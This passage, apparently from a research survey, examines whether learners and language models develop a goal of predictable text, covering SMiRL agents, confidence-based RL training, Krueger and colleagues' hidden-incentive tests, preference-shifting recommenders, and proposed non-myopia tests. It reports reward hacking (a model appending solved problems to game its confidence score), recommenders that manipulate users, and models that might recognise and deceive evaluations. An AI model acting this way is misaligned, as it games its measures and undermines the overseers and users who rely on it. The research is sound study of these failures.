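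Their method takes a lot of computation, because the software has to run the model once for every word in the vocabulary before it can choose one. In the version of their paper published in 2020, Braverman and colleagues stress that the correction provably lowers surprisal on human text, whereas temperature and similar adjustments come with no such guarantee. Lowering the temperature can make a model's text more predictable while making its predictions of human text worse, so we can infer little from a drop in entropy alone about whether those predictions have improved.

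### Sharpening whole texts

Cao and colleagues, whose measurements of entropy drift appeared in the previous section, also worked out a correction that looks ahead to the end of the text:

π(x) ∝ exp{(1 + α) log p(x) − αH(x)}

It combines sharpening and tilting, and a single number, α, controls both. If α = 1, the sharpening alone is the same as a temperature of 0.5, which favours A in our example. But the tilt, with β = 1, is strong enough to reverse this, so the model picks B about 77% of the time.

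The combination comes from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead of single words. Suppose word x has N equally likely continuations. Each complete text then has a probability of p(x)/N. If we raise these to the power 1 + α and add them up, the total weight for x is

N·[p(x)/N]^(1+α) = p(x)^(1+α)·N^(−α)

The entropy of N equally likely continuations is log N, so the last factor is the tilt, exp(−αH(x)). When they are not equally likely, the formula is a first-order approximation that works best for small α.

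Sharpening whole texts favours a word with few continuations because each complete text that begins with it keeps a larger share of the word's probability. The same effect explains why a search for the single most probable continuation produces monotonous text. Look-ahead steering can therefore arise from a purely mechanical procedure if that procedure compares whole texts. A positive β in a model's choices would rule out word-by-word sharpening, but not sharpening in general. Sharpening whole texts also implies c = 1 + β, so an experimenter who estimates both can check whether the tilt is larger than sharpening would produce.

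Cao and colleagues prove that their correction can bring a model's entropy into line with its surprisal on human text without making its predictions of that text worse. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict the entropy of the remaining text accurately. The H in their formula is the entropy of the corrected model, so the procedure has to work backwards from the last word, fitting a separate predictor for each position and each candidate word. They call this impractical. By contrast, the entropy reductions they got from lower temperatures and chat training came with higher surprisal on human text.

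### An agent rewarded for familiar states

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used it to train agents that played video games and controlled simulated robots. The agents' only reward was for seeing familiar things.

At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, such as the arrangement of blocks in Tetris. A separate statistical model estimates how probable that state is, based on the states the agent has seen so far in the current run. The reward is

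r = log p(new state | states seen so far)

which is minus the surprisal of the new state. The statistical model then adds the new state to its history, and the agent acts again. The agent also receives the statistical model's parameters and the number of steps so far. It can therefore learn that a strange place will become familiar if it stays there.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is an unfamiliar experience, but the view inside hardly changes. Suppose each step outside has a surprisal of 2 nats, each of the 10 steps spent building has 3, and each step in the finished shelter has 0.5. Over 100 steps, staying outside adds up to 200 nats and building a shelter to 75, but over 15 steps, staying outside adds up to 30 and building to 32.5. An agent that minimises total surprisal should therefore build only if enough time remains.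 By varying the time remaining, an experimenter can check whether an agent accepts more surprisal now for less later.

In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving and fill the board unless the player clears rows. After long training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained to avoid losing. In scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, and another kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents with the opposite reward, for novelty, got worse at Tetris as they made more varied piles of blocks, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff.

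In these games the familiar states are also the safe ones, so an agent that only wanted to survive would play much the same way. Good play therefore doesn't show that an agent prefers familiar states. Another of Berseth and colleagues' experiments separates the two aims better. Before play began, they loaded the statistical model's history with a picture of a Tetris board showing a box or a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the falling pieces into something like that pattern. Changing what counted as familiar changed the agent's behaviour, although the rules for losing stayed the same.

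### Why the surroundings must be unstable

In a world where nothing happens by itself, an agent can keep its surroundings predictable by doing nothing, and its behaviour is then the same as an idle system's. In an unstable world such as Tetris, new pieces keep disturbing the board, so the player has to act to restore order.

Berseth and colleagues measured this instability by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The table below gives some of their results relative to an agent that acted at random, so a negative number means that an agent visited less varied states than the random one. They added the two differences together and treated a clearly negative total as the sign of an unstable world.

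| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| RiverRaid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris and the two Doom scenarios, acting at random produced about as much variety as seeking novelty, and the SMiRL agent produced considerably less. In Berzerk, the SMiRL agent barely improved on random play.

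This measure doesn't quite suit our purpose because it compares the SMiRL agent with one that presses buttons at random, which is not idle. In a completely still world, a random agent would wander and see many states, while an agent that pressed nothing would see only one. The SMiRL agent could then beat the random agent by a wide margin by doing nothing. This may partly explain the result in Gravitar, where the SMiRL agent's entropy was 26.5 below the random agent's even though the total was positive. To distinguish a goal of predictability from inactivity, an experimenter should compare the trained agent with one that does nothing, in worlds where the inactive agent sees high entropy.

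Another of their games, HauntedHouse, tests whether an agent will accept more surprise early on to get less later. Enemies chase the agent through a maze with a safe room on the far side. The doors on the way move between runs, so looking for them exposes the agent to unfamiliar states. A successful agent had higher surprisal than usual early in the run and much lower surprisal once it reached the room. Berseth and colleagues call this delayed gratification. But the basic SMiRL agent didn't explore enough to find the room. The successful one also received a bonus for visiting states it had rarely seen, which would itself encourage early surprises. Gradually removing the bonus during training, and then measuring the behaviour again, would show whether the lower surprisal in the room was enough to sustain the search.

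SMiRL's reward also differs from a preference for predictable text because it depends on how common a state has been, not on how well the previous state predicts it. A page that counts upwards from 1 is easy to predict, but every number on it is new, so a SMiRL agent would get a low reward for counting and a high one for writing the same number repeatedly. A test that worked on SMiRL agents could therefore miss a language model that preferred counting, lists or well-known poems.

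### The dark room

The dark-room problem is an objection aimed mainly at the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep the surprisal of their sensations low. This theory was one of the inspirations for SMiRL. According to the objection, if an animal's deepest aim were to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Animals don't do this, so it seems that avoiding surprise cannot be what drives them.

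Defenders of the theory can answer that surprisal depends on what an animal expects. An animal that expects to be fed and to have company would find an empty room more and more surprising. This answer saves the theory, but it also lets it fit almost any behaviour. For any reward r(s), we can define a set of expectations

p(s) ∝ exp(r(s))

so that log p(s) equals r(s) minus a constant. An agent that seeks unsurprising states under these expectations is just an agent that seeks the reward. The Tetris checkerboard is a small example, since Berseth and colleagues could get the agent to make a picture by making that picture "expected". If we want to say that a system prefers predictability and not something else, we therefore have to fix the expectations independently of the behaviour that we are trying to explain. In a language model we can use the probabilities it gives to text.

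A better answer is that real rooms do not stay dark and quiet. The animal gets hungry, the weather changes and predators arrive, so the animal must keep acting for its life to stay predictable. Berseth and colleagues choose unstable games for this reason. Exploring briefly may also prevent many surprises later, as in HauntedHouse.

These answers explain why a creature might leave the room, but they don't show that it always will. If the room is safe and stable, a system that only minimises surprise should stay there. Whether it stays also depends largely on what it can observe, because, as Berseth and colleagues note, including or excluding a kind of observation changes what surprises the agent. An agent that can't sense hunger could starve in the dark room without being surprised.

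A language model writing by itself is in something like a dark room, because nobody else adds words that could disturb a text once it has become repetitive. An experimenter could separate a copying bias from a goal of predictability by disturbing the text. Suppose a program inserts a random sentence after every paragraph, and the examples at the start of the text show that the interruptions stop whenever a paragraph contains the word "marble". A model with a copying bias might resume its old pattern after each interruption. A model with a goal of predictability should write "marble" more often than in a matching text where the word has no effect. An arbitrary word is better than a request such as "please stop", because any character in a story might say that when someone keeps interrupting.

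### Training a model on its own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to reward language models for being confident, hoping to improve their reasoning without supplying correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcing a model's high-confidence outputs improved its reasoning with no external supervision. It notes that this approach is odd by the field's usual standards, because exploration methods mostly try to increase entropy.

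*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of a method called Intuitor. A model writes seven solutions to each mathematics problem. Software scores each solution by how confident the model was while writing it, and training raises the probability of solutions that score above the average of the seven. The process never checks whether an answer is right.

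Their measure of confidence, self-certainty, is the divergence from a uniform distribution U (one that gives every word the same probability) to the model's probabilities p, averaged over the words of the response:

self-certainty = average of KL(U‖p)

One distribution can have both higher self-certainty and higher entropy than another. Take a vocabulary of four words. If their probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.24 bits and the self-certainty about 2.99 bits. If the probabilities are 50%, 49.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the entropy rises to about 1.02 bits and the self-certainty to about 3.48 bits. Self-certainty increases a lot when some words become very unlikely, even if the remaining words are about equally likely. A model trained on it is therefore a less direct example of a predictability seeker than the method's description suggests.

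The method worked surprisingly well. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
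| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer in the group | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Confidence can serve as a proxy for correctness because the two tend to go together. A model might answer one problem correctly 60% of the time and another only 30% of the time, giving the same wrong answer to the second problem in the other 70% of cases. Making it always give its most common answer raises its accuracy to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Overall accuracy improves if problems of the first kind are common enough. This account fits the good results from rewarding the most common answer, but it doesn't explain why self-certainty did better on programming.

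Training on self-certainty did not make the models more repetitive. Before training, the still smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. After training, it did this much less and wrote coherent reasoning. The 3B model began to write longer solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that working through more steps makes a model more certain of what comes next. On CRUXEval-O, models often wrote out their reasoning before the structured answer, even though they were instructed to put it inside.

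Writing extra steps that make the answer easier to predict is close to what we would expect from a predictability goal. But the models rewarded for correct answers also became more confident and wrote longer solutions, though their length increased less. Working through the steps helps a model get the answer right, even without a reward for confidence.

### How the training collapses

A clearer sign came when Zhao and colleagues changed which model measured confidence. In the main version of their method, the model that writes the solutions also scores them, so the scoring changes as the model learns. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring instead, the model being trained began, after about 100 updates, to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

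This trick works because the score is an average over all the words. Suppose an answer of 200 words has an average self-certainty of 15, and the model adds 300 words of easy material with an average of 25. The new average is (200·15 + 300·25)/500 = 21. The original answer is no better, and the full text may contain more total surprisal than before because it is longer. If the model had been rewarded for low total surprisal instead, it could have improved its score by stopping early. The best strategy depends on details like how the score is calculated, so an experimenter who expects a predictability seeker to produce one particular kind of text could easily miss it.

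The combination of rising confidence and falling accuracy helps distinguish the effects of rewarding confidence from those of rewarding correctness. A model rewarded for correct answers would gain nothing from a second, unrequested problem.

Our tilt formula helps to explain why the penalty for straying from the original model didn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues' objective rewards self-certainty and subtracts 0.005 times the divergence from the original model. When the scorer is frozen, the exact optimum multiplies each response's original probability by exp(self-certainty/0.005), which is the tilt formula with a strength of 200. A response that scored 0.1 higher would become about 500 million times more likely relative to the others. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and the method rescales the scores within each group, but the calculation shows how weak the penalty is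 against a trick that raises the score.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, letting the scorer change along with the model prevented the trick and kept training stable, but this doesn't guarantee stability in general. If a model gives the same reply to every question and is nearly certain of every word, its entropy is close to zero and no other reply can do much better. *Two is better than one* (2026) calls uncontrolled entropy minimisation the primary driver of collapse in this kind of training, and cites a report of self-trained models that gave identical outputs whatever the input. Such collapse is the language model's version of the dark room. The paper proposes combining a reward for the answer with a reward for the whole response, and restraining the words that do most to reduce entropy. It reports that models trained this way remained stable and did better on mathematics and programming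 than models trained with a single reward of this type.

But collapse does not reliably show that training rewarded predictability. When Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with other rewards, both a reward for low entropy and a random reward led to catastrophic collapse. A random reward is unrelated to predictability, so the collapse it led to must have another cause.

Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce entropy when the reward is for something else. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training makes successful responses more likely, the model tries fewer alternatives, and training reinforces an even narrower set. For example, suppose a model initially chooses equally often between two correct proofs. If one happens to come up more often and training reinforces it until the model chooses it 90% of the time, the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to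 about 0.47 bits, even though both proofs earn the same reward.

Two other papers support this account. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured entropy at the first word of each response, where no earlier words of the model's own can affect it. Entropy there fell with training, and it was much lower after training on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models rewarded for answers that software can check. Their entropy fell faster on the kinds of problems they trained on than on other kinds. But performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, and the amount lost depended on technical settings and on how varied the training problems were. A model trained with reinforcement learning may therefore write very predictable text without ever having been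 rewarded for predictability.

Even the model that added solved problems might not have a predictability goal in the full sense. It developed this new way to raise its score over about 100 updates, as it generated many responses and training reinforced the ones that scored well. The finished model may have only a habit of adding an easy problem. An experimenter could test this by stopping the training, preventing the model from adding a second problem, and seeing whether it switches to other easy material that it rarely wrote before, such as a long restatement of the question or a familiar theorem.

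## Learners that pay now to make later targets easier

A news site that predicts which articles its readers will click can improve its accuracy by learning more about those readers. Its accuracy will also rise if the readers become easier to predict, perhaps because those with unusual tastes leave. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of whether a learner will simplify its own future inputs, even if it has to do worse at first.

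Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own outputs cause. Such shifts are common and often welcome. A good collision alarm, for example, makes collisions rarer and so changes its own data as its designers want. Language models cause a shift whenever they generate text, because, as *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* points out, words a model samples from itself carry less new information about the outside world than words in a human document. A shift alone is therefore little evidence of why the learner caused it. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learner causes a shift because the shift improves its score.

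### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way.

Suppose some of a news site's readers are easier to predict than others. This creates an incentive for the site's prediction software to drive the others away. If the software adjusts itself only according to whether the current reader clicked, it gets no information about who comes back, and the incentive stays hidden. Comparing several versions of the software over a month could reveal the incentive. Even then, the software might not learn to drive readers away, because working out which articles do so may be too hard.

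Pre-training on fixed documents gives a model no incentive to make text predictable, because its output can't change the documents. Where an incentive does exist, a learner that doesn't pursue it may be too weak to find it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A bad prediction that removes later noise

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both vary randomly around zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's previous prediction of y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly zero.

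If the learner predicts c for y₂, its expected squared error is

E[(y₂ − c)²] = 1 + c²

so the best prediction for the present step is zero. But a prediction just above 0.5 adds only about 0.25 to the error now, and it removes an error of σ² at the next step. With σ² = 1, the totals for a learner that always makes the same prediction are:

| Prediction of y₂ | Error on y₂ | Error on y₁ | Total per step |
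|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The trade is worthwhile only if σ² is more than 0.25, so σ² = 0.1 can serve as a control. At that value, a learner that makes high predictions to make later targets easier should return to predicting zero, while one that overestimates y₂ for some unrelated reason should keep doing so.

Ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, passed the test. At each step it changes the prediction to lower the present error. The slope of that error is 2c, so the change is always towards zero, and the calculation leaves out the prediction's effect on the next step.

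Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. After every T steps, software replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The learners still used gradient descent within each interval, and the definition of a good prediction stayed the same, but they now often failed the test. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner worth copying, and with short intervals, which give the software more chances to copy it.

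The software scored each learner only on the last step of the interval, but it still favoured learners that accept more error now to make later targets easier. A learner that predicts 0.51 on the last step probably did so on the step before as well. If it did, its expected error on the last step is 1.26, compared with 2 for an honest learner, so it tends to win.

The successful learner is just a pair of numbers. If an experimenter changed the rule so that only predictions below −0.5 removed the noise, it would keep predicting 0.51 until further training corrected it, adding 0.26 to its loss at each step for no benefit. The learner incurs a loss that brings a later gain, but it can't find a new way to get that gain without more training.

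### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, although both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

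Cooperating lowers the present reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. If the learner gives the next reward a weight of γ relative to the present one, it does better by cooperating when γ is more than ½. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the learner should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p gets an average reward of (p − 1)/2 per step, so cooperating every time gives the highest average reward in the long run, even though it is the worst policy for a learner that should care only about the present reward.

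The basic learner used REINFORCE, which makes actions more probable when they earn a high reward, and it learned to defect. Adding population-based training again produced a good deal of cooperation. Some learners might fail to defect through chance or poor training, so Krueger and colleagues also ran baselines in which cooperating did not reduce the immediate reward, or increased it.

The extra layer of training could produce cooperation in two ways. To isolate one of them, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1, because a total over several steps includes the later benefit of cooperating.

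But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns ½, so the software copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy also earns ½, because the last move in its own game was cooperative, while the original now earns −½. If we follow the example a few steps further, both defectors are soon playing against their own earlier defections and earning −½ each. The software then replaces them one after the other with cooperators, so defection never takes over.

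### Cooperation without foresight

The strangest result came from Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used no extra layer of training, gave future rewards no weight, and had the learner act at random 10% of the time. In 3 of 5 runs, it still kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

Each estimate was the average reward that the learner had received for that move. From the reward table, these averages are

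Q(cooperate) = P(cooperated last time | cooperates now) − 1

Q(defect) = P(cooperated last time | defects now) − ½

If the learner's last move were unrelated to its present one, the two probabilities would be equal and the estimate for defecting would be ½ higher. The two estimates are equal if the learner's cooperative moves follow earlier cooperation 50 percentage points more often than its defections do.

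In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. The formulas then imply that the last move was cooperative in 93% of cases where the learner cooperated, but only 43% where it defected. An average reward of −0.07 implies that the learner cooperated about 86% of the time, which agrees with the observed rate.

The correlation builds up because the learner alternates between long spells of cooperating and short spells of defecting. While it is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns ½, which raises its estimate for defecting until it switches. It then defects repeatedly, earns −½ each time and switches back. It never estimates how a move will affect its next reward.

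The effect is fragile. It appeared only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner a false memory of one defection with a reward of −½ and started it as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. With this start, 10 of 30 runs, including the original five, ended in mostly cooperative play. The cooperation lasted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a theoretical reason to expect this failure to settle. They study situations in which the reward depends directly on the learner's policy, its probabilities of taking each action. In their example, other drivers discover that a self-driving car is timid and start cutting in front of it. They prove that if a learner of this type comes to have accurate estimates and its random exploration dies away, it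 can settle only on a policy for which every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by ½ under any fixed policy, so a learner that settled on cooperating would eventually discover this. They also show that how often a learner takes each action can settle down even if its policy never does. Krueger and colleagues' learner seems to have done something similar, although its exploration never died away, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the theorem to argue for evaluating whole policies rather than learning values for separate actions. A learner that compared whole policies would cooperate here, because always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −½.

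A learner can therefore appear to invest in its future when it has no foresight. An experimenter could test for foresight by letting a coin choose every other move. Cooperating would still add 1 to the next reward, but the move before each of the learner's own would now be random. On its own turns, the learner would average −½ for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A learner that goes only by those rewards should therefore defect, while one that takes the next reward into account should still cooperate.

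### News readers who change

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network picks the top article by predicting what the reader will click. Readers of that type then become more likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the article. Their interest in its topic also grows relative to other topics.

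One experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training, which copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps. Population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. The readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Greater accuracy could explain much of this, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulation that deepens their interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only above about 60% accuracy. They suggest that only fairly accurate recommenders could respond to the incentive. If so, a weak model that passes a test of this kind may fail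 it once it becomes more capable.

Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is an imperfect control, because accuracy partly results from the change in readership. A recommender might be 70% accurate because it predicts ten types of reader well, or because only one type is left. It would be better to measure each recommender's skill on a frozen copy of the original readership and compare those of equal skill. The results also held only if the mix of readers was roughly even at the start and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

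### Giving the benefit to another learner

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the learner that takes its place gets the reward of 1. Population-based training copies learners that outscore the others, so cooperating now puts a learner at a disadvantage both by lowering its own score and by raising a rival's.

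With swapping, the results of both tests were almost the same as without population-based training, except with ten learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperative play, probably because the previous move now belonged to a different learner, which broke the correlation. Swapping therefore removes both the reward for foresight and the correlation that can imitate foresight. If a learner stops cooperating with swapping, we still don't know which of the two had made it cooperate, though the coin test would distinguish them.

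Swapping failed in the news simulation. The copies start with identical readers but diverge, so each swap gives a recommender readers with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping made learning harder under ordinary training and had little effect on the shift under population-based training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping slowed learning at first, so interests drifted less, but later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up drifting more. They also point out that a learner eventually returns to each copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

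Farquhar and colleagues' own method instead scores a recommender as though readers' interests had developed independently of its recommendations, for instance as they would have if the articles had been random. The recommender can still raise its score by predicting readers well, but not by changing their interests. In their simulation, this reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated readers always grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some.

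The difference in drift with and without the modified score is an estimate of the incentive's contribution, and the rest of the drift is a side effect. An experimenter who measured only the total drift would wrongly attribute all of it to the incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent walking towards an ice cream. A long route gives a reward of 1, and a short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the modified score takes the long route, unless the person has already fallen in. Taking advantage of an easy situation is therefore different from bringing it about. A language model that continues a loop started by an experimenter is only taking advantage of an easy situation.

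### Recommenders with real users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats his argument and adds that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

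In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They used records of past behaviour to train a model of how users change, so that developers could estimate a new recommender's influence before releasing it. One baseline they suggest for judging that influence is how preferences would shift without interference from the system. The method worked well on simulated users.

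*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis, deliberately gives simulated recommenders an incentive to manipulate users' political opinions. It explicitly does not claim that real systems do this, but its recommenders could be used to check whether a test can detect manipulation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses the mechanical case, in which a recommender assumes its users' preferences never change even though its recommendations change them. Such a recommender influences people only as a side effect.

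Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called "barrier-to-exit" to examine whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. A rising barrier could come from a system that gains by keeping people's preferences fixed, or from one that has become better at finding books like those they already buy. To tell which, researchers would need to change what the system gains from its influence and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can rarely do this because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary.

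### From learning algorithms to language models

Krueger and colleagues' tests compare learning algorithms, so using them on a trained language model changes what they measure. During training, context swapping alters which behaviour the algorithm reinforces. Once the parameters stop changing, swapping can affect behaviour only if the model can detect it. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma test has a single parameter and cannot see its past moves, so after training it would cooperate just as often regardless of who received the benefit. A language model can at least read the history of the game.

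This lets us use swapping as a test. Suppose a text consists of many short rounds, each starting with either "amber" or "slate". "Slate" appears 10% of the time and is always followed by the same familiar 20-word refrain. "Amber" is followed by 20 words drawn at random from a list of eight, each with a surprisal of 3 bits. An accurate model should give "slate" a probability of 10%. When the model is predicting the opening words of the original text, raising this to 50% would add about 0.53 bits to its average surprisal on those words. But if the model is writing the opening words itself, and its total surprisal on the refrain is about 2 bits, the same change would reduce its surprisal by an average of 23 bits per round.

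The experimenter then runs two copies of the model and lets each copy's word decide which passage the other receives. The example rounds at the start must follow the same rule so that the model can learn it. The original and swapped versions should contain similar numbers of refrains. If the model overuses "slate" because of a simple habit, it should do so in both versions. If its goal is to make its own later text predictable, it should overuse the word only when its own choice brings the refrain.

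A model could also prefer predictable text in every copy, and then swapping would make no difference. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* distinguishes concern for later words in the same response from concern for words in other responses. Its authors would be "really surprised" to find concern for other responses in versions of GPT-3, but thought the question would become more interesting as models became more sophisticated.

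To run the prisoner's dilemma test on a language model, researchers need a way to tell the model what its goal is. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by a co-author of the original tests, considers two options. Researchers could explain the goal in a prompt, but a failure would then be hard to interpret and might depend heavily on the wording. Or they could fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning that rewards only the present move. The post treats cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and as a reason not to deploy it.

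That conclusion seems too strong, given what happened with Q-learning. The fine-tuning method might itself produce cooperation through a correlation between moves. Researchers should first apply the same method to a newly initialised network, which has no goals from pre-training, and treat only the language model's extra cooperation as evidence about the language model. A language model might also take its present choice as a sign of what it chose last time, and cooperate for that reason without caring about the next reward. The coin test would help here too, as long as the model knew that the coin had chosen the previous move.

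The post's author also worries that a model may recognise the test from the original paper, which is probably in its training data, and behave deceptively. A more elaborate environment would be harder to recognise. Neutral names for the moves would also help, because "cooperate" might prompt a chat model to act like a considerate person.

A single version of any of these games would provide little evidence, so researchers need to vary many features and see which ones matter. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, provides a method. They tested 23 language models for unsanctioned behaviour while changing 12 features of the surroundings, six strategic and six not, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the behaviour. In a test for a predictability goal, the strategic features could include the size of the later gain, the number of rounds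 left and which copy receives the easy passage. The non-strategic features could include word choice, word order and page layout. A model with the goal should respond mainly to the strategic features, and should stop accepting a loss now when it exceeds the later gain.

The number of distinct prompts also matters. Murphy and a co-author built the prompts for their InstructGPT experiment from only about 32 sets of statements and 25 templates, and they advised readers to treat the error bars as too narrow.

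## Preparing for later words without steering the text

The learners in those tests were so small that there was little inside them to study. Researchers can study the internals of language models, and since 2024 they have found a good deal of evidence that these models look ahead. A model can look ahead in three ways, and only one of them would amount to a predictability goal, although some people call looking ahead "planning", which sounds close to having a goal.

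By the end of a couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the network may have worked out which words would rhyme, and it can store the result for later. It may then choose the words "His hunger was like a starving" because they lead up to a later word, "rabbit". Or it might prefer "rabbit" to "habit" because the text after "rabbit" will be easier to predict, and only this preference would be a predictability goal.

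Average surprisal is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the model's errors. Storing information makes later predictions more accurate, which reduces the penalty without changing the text. Planning a rhyme does change the text, but the aim is to produce the rhyme, whereas a model with a predictability goal would change the text to lower its entropy.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can to some extent read later words from a network's internal state before the network has produced them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations. In the first, pre-caching, the network does some work only for later positions. In the second, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes something for the present prediction that also happens to help later ones. For example, a network might infer that the writer of a letter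 is French in order to predict the next word, and the same fact might help it predict a place name two sentences later.

Training can reward pre-caching even though it scores each prediction separately. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but we can imagine a separate copy, θᵢ, for each position i. Let ℓⱼ be the average surprisal at position j. Because of attention, ℓⱼ depends on all the copies from θ₁ to θⱼ. Training follows the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in the parameters on the total:

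∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

For a text with three positions, the sum has six terms:

| | Surprisal at 1 | Surprisal at 2 | Surprisal at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | present | later | later |
| Computation at 2 | – | present | later |
| Computation at 3 | – | – | present |

The diagonal terms adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there, while the off-diagonal terms adjust it to improve later predictions, which encourages pre-caching.

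Under teacher forcing, no term accounts for how the model's chosen word affects the later text. The off-diagonal terms therefore reward a model for preparing to predict the text, but not for changing it.

Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms, which they call myopic training. Each position can still read the results from earlier positions, but the training signal no longer flows back to them, so a computation gets no credit for helping later. The aim is a set of parameters θ̃ that satisfies

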